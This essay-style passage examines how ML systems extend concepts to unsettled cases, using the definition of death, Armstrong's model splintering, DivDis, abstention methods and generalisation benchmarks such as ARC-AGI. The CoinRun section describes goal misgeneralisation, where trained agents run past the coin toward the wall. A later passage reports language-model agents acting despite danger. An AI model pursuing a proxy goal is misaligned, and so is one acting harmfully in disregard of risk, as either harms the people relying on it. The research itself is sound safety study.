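The cat with the elephant's skin suggests a different problem, that networks may keep the wrong features. Adversarial examples suggest this too. They are images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong label. Buckner has suggested that some of them involve real patterns that people cannot perceive but that might be useful for prediction. If so, the network has abstracted something other than the concept people have.

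Even a network that made the same abstractions as people would have difficulty with unsettled cases, because what counts as nuisance variation depends on the labels and on what varied in the examples. A triangle's position varies while its label stays the same, so a network can learn to ignore position. But the records contained only patients whose heart and brain were both working or whose heart had stopped, so a network could not learn from them whether to ignore a difference in brain function when the heart is beating. Buckner's account plausibly explains how networks recognise new triangles, but not how they could choose between two criteria that had always gone together.

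### Tests that come with an answer key

Most of the tests above compare a model's output with an answer that people already accept. The mathematics makes the same assumption. Xu and colleagues define the extrapolation error of a model $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),g(x))\big],$$

where $P$ is a distribution of inputs outside the range of the training data and $g$ is the function that the model should have learned. Kang and colleagues assume that the correct labels of strange inputs follow the same relationship to the inputs as in training. Both assumptions suit sketches of cats, but patients on ventilators in 1968 had no agreed $g$. A hospital could have supplied labels, but the result would then have measured agreement with that hospital.

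High scores on these tests are good evidence of how a system will classify other settled cases. They are also some evidence about unsettled cases, because a system that cannot recognise a cat in a sketch probably has not learned enough about cats to be useful in classifying Waismann's cat. But among systems that pass, a higher score does not show that a system would extend the concept better.

Unusually, researchers can learn something from the picture of the cat and the elephant without deciding which answer is right. They could run a similar experiment by giving a classifier invented patients whose heartbeat, breathing and brain function vary independently, and recording which changes reverse the label. With the linear classifier described at the start, they would find that any two signs are enough for "alive". Doctors could then ask whether there is any reason to accept that rule, and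 there does not seem to be one, since the rule only counts ticks on a form.

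## Can a system notice that its concept has split and choose among extensions?

The classifier that counts ticks follows one of the 64 rules that fit its two examples, and its output does not reveal the other 63. A system could instead keep several rules, check whether they agree about each new case, and ask someone when they do not. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford before joining the company Aligned AI, has built a research programme around this idea. He explains it in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.

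### What happened to "mass"

Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts on which someone based a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending those concepts across the break. One of his examples is inertial mass, which needed a Newtonian universe to make sense. In Newton's physics a moving body has momentum $mv$, where $m$ is the same at every speed. In relativity it has momentum

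$$p=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}\,v,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. "Mass" could now mean $m$, or it could mean the whole fraction, which grows with speed. For an airliner the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so nothing in the way people used the word before relativity favoured either. At 60% of the speed of light they differ by a quarter.

Armstrong thinks a concept in physics usually has only one real successor, though he allows that physicists may have discarded others. Mass seems to be an example, since textbooks used both relativistic mass and rest mass for decades before most physicists settled on rest mass. He thinks temperature still has two successors, a quantity that relates energy to entropy and the feeling of a hot day. The ancient elements of air and fire have no real successor in physics.

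Splintering comes in degrees. A car painted a new colour is clearly still a car. At the other extreme, *Concept Extrapolation*, the introduction to a series of posts on the subject, mentions defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

*Concept Extrapolation*, a 2023 primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, including Armstrong, uses death as its first example. A police AI that had learned to equate death with the heart stopping would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues say that people have since updated the concept, generally to brain death, and they recommend extending a concept in a way that preserves as much of its meaning as possible. Their account makes the change sound easier than it was, since the Harvard committee and its opponents could both claim to be preserving what "dead" had meant.

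### The small black dog

In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, Armstrong imagines people in a place where the only dogs they have seen are small and black, and where they have seen no other black animals or black objects of that size. "Small and black" is then a perfect test for dogs, which he calls a distinction because it separates dogs from everything else in that environment without defining what a dog is. These people then travel and find white poodles and black rocks. If they extend the distinction, they will count the rocks as dogs but not the poodles. If they instead learned "dog" by generalising from examples to a natural kind of thing, which he calls an ostensive definition, they will include the poodles and leave out the rocks.

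Armstrong thinks neural networks usually fail outside their training data because they have learned a distinction and keep applying it there. He explains the story of Plato and the chicken in the same way. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and when Diogenes held up a plucked chicken, Plato added "with broad flat nails". He didn't consider whether the chicken might be human, so "featherless biped" had never been his actual definition.

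Someone cannot tell from the examples alone whether she has learned a definition or a distinction. Armstrong assumes for simplicity that there is a single natural way to extend a definition, but admits that there could be many. He also points out that people fit dogs into a framework they already have, in which animals move, change posture and persist from one day to the next. Someone who knows this about animals has a reason to leave out the rocks. Background knowledge helps less with death. The Harvard committee treated the heartbeat as a distinction, while a defender of the older criterion would call it part of the definition.

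The order in which new cases arrive can also matter. Suppose the people with small black dogs next see wolves and Saint Bernards, decide that both are dogs, and get used to the wider concept. When they later see every kind of animal, they may extend it to a category of "dog-wolves". If they had seen all the animals at once, they might have formed the ordinary category of dogs. Two systems could therefore see the same cases in different orders, follow precedent at every step, and end up with different concepts.

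### A formalism for splintering

Armstrong has a mathematical description of model splintering, though he is unsure how useful it is. A world model consists of some features and a probability distribution $P$ over their values. For a gas, the features might be pressure, volume and temperature, and the ideal gas law determines which combinations are likely. A newer model has different features, such as the positions and speeds of atoms, and its own distribution $P'$. A translation $r$ converts the new features into the old ones, so we can work out what the new model implies about pressure, volume and temperature. Call the result $r(P')$. If

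$$r(P')=P,$$

the new model adds detail without contradicting the old one, and Armstrong calls it a pure refinement. If the two differ, because the gas contains different kinds of atom, for example, then the new model has also uncovered an error in the old one. The distance between the two distributions measures how far they have come apart.

In the hospital example, the old model gives zero probability to a beating heart with a stopped brain. If ventilated patients of this kind make up one record in 50, the old and new distributions differ by at least 0.02 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A system could detect that something had changed by calculating this distance. But the distance would be the same whether these patients were alive or dead, so the system could not use it to decide how to classify them.

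Armstrong says the formalism is so general that it is easy to construct toy worlds in which extrapolation works and others in which it fails. It works when the old concepts approximated a simple underlying reality, which he thinks is usually the case in physics. He does not think this is true of human values. He says people built legal equality from many situational and partly conflicting feelings about fairness, and that a society starting again from the same feelings might build something different. Such an extension can still be good. He thinks "all men are created equal" leads fairly directly to votes for women, even though the people who wrote the phrase did not intend it.

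### Training rules to disagree

Suppose every husky in a set of training photographs stands on snow and every lion stands on grass. A classifier could label them all correctly by learning to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds. Training usually produces only one of these rules, often the background one, because white and green are easy to tell apart. Training several networks separately doesn't help much, since they share the same bias and mostly learn the same rule.

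Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method called DivDis for finding both. It needs a second set of photographs that nobody has labelled, including some huskies on grass and lions on snow. The network has a shared body, which turns each photograph into a list of features, and two or more "heads", small final layers that each turn the features into a label. Training minimises

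$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i;f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i R(f_i).$$

$L(f_i)$ is the ordinary loss of head $i$ on the labelled photographs, so every head has to classify those correctly. $I(f_i;f_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads' outputs on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how much one output reveals about the other. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms.

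If the unlabelled set has equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background, and both heads classify by background, then each output determines the other and the mutual information is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. It is also 0.69 if one head always gives the opposite label to the other, because both still use the same feature. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, their outputs are independent and the mutual information is zero. It would also be zero if one head gave every unlabelled photograph the same label. The term $R$ discourages this by penalising a head whose labels occur in unexpected proportions.

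The next step is to choose a head. The system asks a person to label the photographs on which the heads disagree most. If the heads have separated cleanly, a single label for a husky on grass is enough. Lee and colleagues also describe a way to choose without new labels, using heat maps that show which parts of a training image each head relied on. If the maps show that one head responds to the animal and the other to the snow, a person can keep the one that responds to the animal.

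Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on versions of three standard datasets in which the shortcut predicted every training label. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on its worst group, the combination of label and shortcut on which it was least accurate.

| What the classifier should detect | Shortcut | Guessing | Standard training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Water or land behind it | 50% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
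| Mouth slightly open in a photograph of a celebrity | Lipstick | 50% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Words such as "never" | 33.3% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis had unlabelled examples and 16 extra labels that standard training lacked, so the comparison between them is unequal. But with only four extra labels, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128. Training for disagreement was essential to these results. When Lee and colleagues instead trained two networks separately on the bird photographs and used the extra labels to pick the better one, that network's worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a similar method and reports that earlier techniques for adapting to new data did no better than standard training when the shortcut and the label were completely correlated.

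The gain was much smaller on a naturally occurring shortcut. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. Lee and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranked a patient with the condition but no drain above a patient without the condition. The rate rose from 71.7% with standard training to 73.7% with DivDis.

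Existing use settles all of these cases. People know that a waterbird on land is a waterbird, and the researchers had the right answers from the start.

### Which differences the unlabelled data reveal

Armstrong draws a lesson about concepts from a very simple task in which each training image shows one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use the upper left curve of the top zero or any of hundreds of other fragments, so the labels allow a huge number of extensions. The unlabelled images determine which question is useful. If many show a zero above a one, it is useful to ask whether the label depends on the top or the bottom digit. A different question would be useful if the images included digits whose left and right halves came from different numbers.

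The unlabelled data thus determine which splits in a concept the system can find. In the hospital example, unlabelled records from before ventilators would reveal no splits. Records from an intensive-care unit in 1965 would separate heart function from brain function. Separating the functions of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which British and American standards treat differently, would also require records of hormone levels.

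### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin. Researchers use it to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When researchers move the coin, trained agents tend to run past it to the right-hand wall.

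In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied Aligned AI's own method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), to this game. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The ACE agent had the same kind of initial training, then explored 50 of the new levels without reward and compared the images it collected with those from training. From this it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person looked at a picture of high-scoring play under each and picked the one with the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function to calculate its reward.

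| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues also checked what the agents did in particular levels. In one, the standard agent jumped against the wall forever, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin behind it. This supports their claim that ACE changed the agent's goal as well as its score. The word "solving" in their title is an overstatement, because the best agent misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the company tested it itself. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also had practice on levels with the coin in new places, which may explain some of its advantage. CoinRun is another settled case, because the designers always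 meant the agent to get the coin.

The agent that maximised the average, which Armstrong and colleagues call "prudent", didn't need a human to choose between the two goals because it could pursue both in the same level. Armstrong suggests that an AI system could often be conservative in this way about human values. People usually care less about each further unit of something they already have, so a mixture of goals can satisfy most of those goals fairly well. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that some extensions are exact opposites. Someone who wants a high bank balance might always want one, or might switch to wanting a low one when some irrelevant number, such as the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, reaches a value it has never had before. Once the number reaches that value, the average of the two goals gives no guidance.

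Armstrong replied that nothing in people's behaviour or stated preferences suggests such reversals. He would ignore them, as people ignore "grue", and he called conservative averaging a placeholder for a better method. His reply is reasonable for bank balances, but it relies on the system already knowing this about people. It also helps less with the ventilated patient, where people actually hold both of the opposed extensions. A hospital that cautiously kept the ventilator on and left the organs in place would be treating the patient as alive, and denying the bed or the organs to people who needed them.

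### Declining to answer

A system that can't choose between extensions can still abstain. Open-set recognition studies classifiers that should detect when an input belongs to a category missing from their training labels. Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, attribute the difficulty of this task to training, which puts a boundary between the classes but doesn't confine each class to the region where its examples lie. The region classified as "cat" therefore extends indefinitely away from the boundary.

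Their remedy is to give each class several output units that compete with one another, and to multiply the units' outputs. With two units per class, training pushes both towards 0.5 on examples of the class, so their product, scaled up by 4, is 1. Far from the training data, the units no longer agree. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the scaled product is only 0.36, which a programmer can treat as a warning. Like DivDis, this method uses disagreement between parts of a network as a sign that the training data don't settle how to classify a case.

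A simpler method is to set a confidence threshold. The classifier answers when its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors but also lowers coverage, the share of cases the classifier answers.

Suppose a classifier receives 900 cases of familiar kinds and 100 from a new category. It would get 45 of the familiar cases wrong and all of the new ones, because it has no label for their category. If it declines to classify cases where its confidence is below 90%, it declines 100 familiar cases, including 30 of the 45 it would get wrong, and 60 new ones. With a threshold of 99%, it declines 400 familiar cases, including 40 of the 45, and 80 new ones.

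| Threshold | Coverage | Errors | Accuracy when it answers | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 145 | 85.5% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | 55 | 93.5% | 160 |
| 99% | 52% | 25 | 95.2% | 480 |

The best threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a referral. Introducing a 90% threshold prevents 90 errors and creates 160 referrals, so it is worthwhile if an error is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a referral. Raising the threshold to 99% prevents 30 more errors but creates 320 more referrals, so it is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 11 times as bad. This calculation can't be used for unsettled cases, because errors in them can't be counted. For those cases, a hospital would have to decide on other grounds, such as who has the authority to declare a death.

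Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, improved this kind of abstention by training on generated examples of categories that a dataset might lack. They prompted GPT-3 with the dataset's labels to generate more of the same sort, and used a smaller model to write examples of each new label. They then trained a classifier to be less confident on these examples than on real ones. Across four datasets, average accuracy over all thresholds was 2.3 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method, and accuracy on familiar categories did not fall. The system proposes new categories, but the classifier uses them only to learn when to abstain.

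### Do systems know when a case is unfamiliar?

Low confidence is a good warning only if the classifier is unsure about the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows why it may not be when two features have nearly always gone together. Suppose the true label depends only on whether feature $a$ is positive, but feature $b$ has nearly always had a similar value, so a maximum-margin classifier learns to use the sign of $a+b$. A new case with $a=0.5$ and $b=-3$ scores −2.5. The classifier gets it wrong with high confidence, because the case is far from the boundary. A system that asks people only about cases near the boundary will not ask about this one.

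The hospital classifier can fail in the same way. With one tick for each sign, the ventilated patient is fairly close to the boundary, so a system that flagged its least certain cases would flag him. Extra ticks for the heartbeat can reverse his label and give the new one high confidence. With ten ticks for the heartbeat and one for each of the other signs, he scores +0.67, while a healthy patient scores +1.

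Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues propose averaging the uncertainty over all the cases from each source, such as a camera or a region, and requesting labels for cases from the sources with the highest averages. In their experiments, this improved accuracy on the worst group compared with selecting uncertain cases individually. A hospital using this method would probably label cases from its intensive-care unit, provided that its records show each patient's ward.

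Agents also have trouble recognising the change in CoinRun. Trinh and colleagues (2024) let agents ask a mentor for help and found that sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs worked poorly. Agents did better with a simple rule of asking for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. Moving the coin leaves the level looking much the same, so a detector has little to find in the image. The simple rule works because the long delay is a sign that the agent is failing, but a classifier gets no such sign when it labels a ventilated patient "dead".

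Results for language models are mixed. Plaut, Khanh and Trinh (2025) found that the probabilities pretrained models give to answers on multiple-choice questions closely match how often those answers are right. The further training that turns a model into a chat assistant breaks this match, though answers with higher probabilities are still more likely to be right. But a multiple-choice question has a right answer, and a model that accurately estimates its chance of finding that answer may still fail to notice when a question has none. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) found that agents built on language models tend to act even when there is danger. When a prompt told the agents that they could quit, and should do so if they could not rule out harm, their average safety score rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness fell by only 0.03. So models can be more cautious than they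 are by default.

### One answer about the wrong patient

Suppose a hospital used DivDis with the two original examples, one patient with all three signs of life and one with none. Its unlabelled records contain equal numbers of healthy patients, dead patients, ventilated patients whose hearts beat but whose brains have stopped, and patients in the middle of a heart transplant. In a transplant patient, the heart has stopped and a machine does the work of the heart and lungs, but the brain still works. One head could learn "alive if the heart beats" and the other "alive if the brain works". The heads' outputs would then be independent across these four groups, so their mutual information, which DivDis trains the heads to minimize, would be zero. The system could then report that its concept of death had split and list the patients on whom the heads disagree.

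The system now selects a patient for a doctor to label. The heads disagree as much about the transplant patients as about the ventilated ones, so it could select either kind. Suppose it selects a transplant patient. The doctor says "alive", as any doctor would. The heart rule labels that patient dead, so the system adopts the brain rule and labels every ventilated patient dead, although the doctor has expressed no view about them. A third rule, "alive if the heart beats or the brain works", agrees with the doctor's answer and with both original examples, but it labels the ventilated patients alive. This rule was never among the system's candidates. Training would even have discouraged a third head from learning it, because the rule's outputs overlap with those of the other two (a mutual information of about 0.22 with each).

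Armstrong anticipates part of this problem. He says many people think his approach relies on human feedback to choose between extensions, but he regards asking a person as a stopgap for current systems. He thinks getting the right extension among the candidates is one of the bigger challenges.

Experiments support him. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on collages of four small images, any one of which was enough to predict the label. With four heads, the best rule for the handwritten digits was 99.4% accurate, but the best rule for the photographs of vehicles was only 53.4% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. A network trained specifically on the photographs reached 68.7%, so DivDis missed most of the usable information in them. Broad pretraining may help by supplying more features for the heads to use, but no head can use a feature that the network does not represent, so a network whose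 inputs contain no information about hormones cannot learn a rule about them.

The mathematics also assumes that one candidate is right. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the "spurious ratio" of a rule $h$ as the share of cases from a distribution $D$ on which it agrees with the true rule $h^*$:

$$r_D^h=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)=h^*(x)\big].$$

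A shortcut has a ratio close to 1 in training, and the aim is to find a rule that still agrees with $h^*$ elsewhere. For huskies and lions, $h^*$ is the rule that classifies by the animal. For death, people disagree about which rule is $h^*$, and someone has to choose one before anyone can calculate the ratio.

The system could instead request a label for a ventilated patient directly. The label would be relevant, but it would depend on who gave it. A hospital in New Jersey might have to give different labels to two patients with identical test results because one had a religious objection. The system would receive each label without the doctor's reasons, so it would have no reasons to draw on when the concept split again.

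The heads' disagreements could even suggest a new category. Two heads with two labels each sort the records into four groups, and a programmer could give a separate label to the group with a beating heart and a stopped brain, which doctors came to call brain-dead. But the heads would separate out a group in the same way for any two features that had stopped occurring together, even if one was the colour of the hospital's forms. People needed a separate word for these patients because they had to decide about burial, inheritance and organ removal, and the hospital's records of three vital signs contain nothing about those.

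## Do language models carry a rule to structurally new cases?

The systems described so far choose among features of a case, such as the animal in a photograph or the snow behind it. Sometimes a justified extension preserves only a relation between the old features, and none of the features themselves. A log across a river is a bridge, and so is a chain of ants that fills a gap for other ants to cross. People also speak of bridging a social gap, which involves no physical span. These cases look nothing alike, but in each one something connects two separate sides.

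Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, gave these examples in remarks that VentureBeat reported when GPT-3 was a leading language model. She argued that a network trained on labelled photographs of bridges would recognise new photographs of bridges but none of these other things, because it had learned only shallow differences between categories. Current language models handle "bridging a social gap" easily, but this is weak evidence against her because the phrase is so common that their training text must contain it many times. A better test would present a familiar relation in a form the models have not seen.

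Even then, someone has to say which relation the new case should preserve. The word "bridge" seems to fit part of a nose because of its shape, a raised strip between two sides, since nothing crosses it. The social use preserves the connection but not the shape. Both uses are now settled, but a person who knew only river bridges could not have worked out which relation each new use would preserve.

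*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three processes called generalisation: forming a general schema from instances, applying it to further situations, and adapting it to a new context, which the paper calls analogy. The main mathematical theories address how schemas are formed, and they assume that new data resemble the old. Theory therefore gives little guidance on whether a language model will apply a rule to cases that look different on the surface or are longer, so researchers have had to test this by experiment.

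### Jumping twice and adding in base 9

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of simple commands paired with sequences of actions. For example, "walk twice" is paired with WALK WALK. In one test, networks were trained on many commands that combined other verbs with words like "twice", but on "jump" only by itself. The networks of the time almost always failed on "jump twice" and similar commands, although they had learned all the parts.

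In 2023, Lake and Baroni found that a different kind of training helped. They trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages, each of which gave its words new meanings, so memorising a word's earlier meanings was no use. The network learned to combine unfamiliar words about as well as people did, and it made some of the same mistakes. It still failed when an answer had to be longer than those it had practised.

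Other researchers kept a familiar task and changed its rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Wu and colleagues, included addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so Kripke's sum, 68 + 57, comes to 136. GPT-4 did much worse than in base 10, though only one number in the procedure had changed. A 2025 successor, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, by Yan and colleagues, replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, and accuracy collapsed.

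Mitchell had drawn a similar conclusion from GPT-3's odd mistakes in arithmetic, which she took as evidence that it lacked a robust concept of "plus". But most people would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, at least at first, so a drop in accuracy is compatible with having the rule but little practice in applying it.

### Eggs and ceramic blanks

A more recent experiment tests separately whether a model can state a rule and whether it can apply it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, use the puzzle about plus and quus to argue that no score on a finite set of new cases can establish that a model has acquired a rule. They recommend testing instead for the general abilities of abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure repeatedly to its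 own output.

Barman and colleagues' main test of abstraction uses 214 pairs of school word problems. In one of them, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The prompt gives each quantity a letter, from $a$ to $d$, and the model has to write a formula for her daily revenue, which is $(a-b-c)d$. The partner problem is about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, reserves 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model receives the formula it wrote, with the new values, and has to calculate (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485. They also asked each model to solve the second problem without a formula.

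| | Solves the new problem directly | Applies its own formula | Applies its own formula when the largest number has 13 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models, a larger and a smaller version of the same open system, seem almost equal on direct answers, but their scores differ by about 15 percentage points when they have to produce a formula and use it. Ordinary benchmarks, which check only the final answer, would miss this difference.

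The fall in the last column has a different cause. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 source problems. It then correctly answered 181 of the matching problems with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with very long ones. The source problems were the same and the formula was correct in both cases, so most of the lost answers must be calculation errors. The accuracy of its direct answers also fell with the long numbers, to 36.4%. Llama-3.1-70B shows the same pattern more strongly. It applied its formula correctly in 59.3% of the ordinary problems and 2.3% of those with long numbers, while still writing a correct formula more than 85% of the time.

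Some very small models wrote the correct formula for an arithmetic problem more often than they computed the correct answer. On simple addition and subtraction problems, after seeing five worked examples, SmolLM2-360M got the formula right 45.8% of the time and the number right only 20.0% of the time. Qwen3-8B did better on the numbers, getting 91.6% of them right and 76.3% of the formulas. The scoring may exaggerate Qwen3-8B's gap, because it counted a correct formula as wrong if it did not match the reference exactly.

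In these experiments, Barman and colleagues tested ten open models with at most 70 billion parameters and no frontier systems. The models could not use a calculator or run code, and the Qwen models' extended reasoning mode was switched off. Barman and colleagues also supplied the variables and their values, so the models never had to decide which quantities mattered. They acknowledge this and add that some of the source problems may have been in the models' pretraining data.

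### Adding by a written rule

To test recursion, Barman and colleagues put a rule for addition in the prompt. The model should add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write the last digit of the result in front of the answer so far, keep the new carry, delete the two digits it has used, and repeat until no digits remain. For 95 + 17, it adds 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 9, 1 and the carry, writes 1 and carries 1, and the last carry completes the answer, 112. The model had to record the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far at every step. A longer sum needs more steps, but each step is no harder.

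Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. Having the rule did help Qwen3-32B with the longest numbers, since it got only 26% of the 35-digit sums right when it answered directly and 14% when it worked step by step in its own way.

But the model did not get most of its correct answers by following the rule. Barman and colleagues report that only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came from a correct execution. This is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which reports no correct executions at all, even under lenient scoring. The appendix also reports that only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums, across all lengths, match the value its last recorded state would return.

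Its answer to 55900 + 40560 shows how this can happen. Qwen3-32B deleted the right digits at each step but added a 0 to the answer every time, whatever the digits were. Its record leads to 100000, but on the next line it gave the correct answer, 96460. Over all the sums, it deleted digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but its new carry was right in only 49.4%, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. Its new digit was right in 14.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

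The same model did much better in geometry. Barman and colleagues gave the models a criterion, such as the condition for three points to lie on one line, asked 500 yes-or-no questions, half of them with the answer "yes", and checked the working behind every correct answer. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0% of the questions correctly, nearly always with sound working (61.6% of all questions). OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, but with sound working on only 17.6% of all questions. A score a little above 50% on such questions is almost no evidence of whether a model applied the criterion.

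### Puzzles that do not state their rule

Other tests, on which frontier models have improved very quickly, require a solver to discover the rule. The foundation ARC Prize runs a series of them called ARC-AGI and released the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025). A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after some change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. For example, a grid might have a row of coloured samples at the top, each with a different number of holes, and grey shapes below. The solver has to give each grey shape the colour of the sample with the same number of holes. The new grid could contain shapes and colours that the examples did not, and a solver who had learned that "two holes means red" would fail if the sample with two holes was now green.

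According to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*, every task in the set is unique and requires only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. Ordinary people can do the tasks without special training. OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its model GPT-6 Astra, and in November ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

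ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with turn-based games. They come with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), so a player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a version of the test that let it write code, GPT-6 Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. As it learned more of the game's rules, it revised its own, adding a program for combat and another for the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

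Without such tools, Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each comes from a different harness, the software that shows the model the game state and passes its moves back. In the Standard harness, the model can take notes, which are all it retains of its earlier thinking. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

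| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Losing its earlier reasoning evidently lowered its score far more than reasoning less did.

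OpenAI had complained about this two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard setup leaves out provider-specific settings to make comparisons between models fair.

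Both positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions, and people have confused the results. The most widely shared comparison was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need much more exploration than a person.

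By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These figures are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if the harness was the same. Several smaller models did well on the grids of ARC-AGI-2 but very badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on the grids and 2.55% on the games, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. It seems much easier to infer a rule from examples chosen to make it clear than to find one by exploration.

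### Missing rules or slips?

A person who knows how to add will usually fail to add two 35-digit numbers in her head, but we don't conclude that she means quus by "plus". Similarly, the Qwen and Llama models may have failed because they never had the rule, or because they had it and made mistakes applying it.

If they simply made slips, we can estimate how accuracy should fall with length. Suppose a model has the same small probability $\varepsilon$ of a slip on each digit, and that the slips are independent. It then gets an $n$-digit sum right with probability

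$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right, which implies an error on about 2% of digits. At that rate, it would get 48% of 35-digit sums right. It got 39%, so a constant error rate per digit could explain most of the decline. The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama-3.1-70B, which got none right, so something else must have gone wrong with its longer sums.

Another of Barman's experiments shows how much writing down intermediate results can help. The models applied rules of one to five operations, such as doubling a number and then subtracting another, to numbers from 1 to 9. Llama-3.1-8B did 99.6% of the individual operations correctly. Its final answer was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to answer at once, but 97.2% of the time when the prompt listed the same operations and also asked for the intermediate results. A model that lacked the rules for these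 operations could not have gained so much from writing down its results. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 support the same point, since its parameters were identical in both harnesses and only its access to its earlier work changed.

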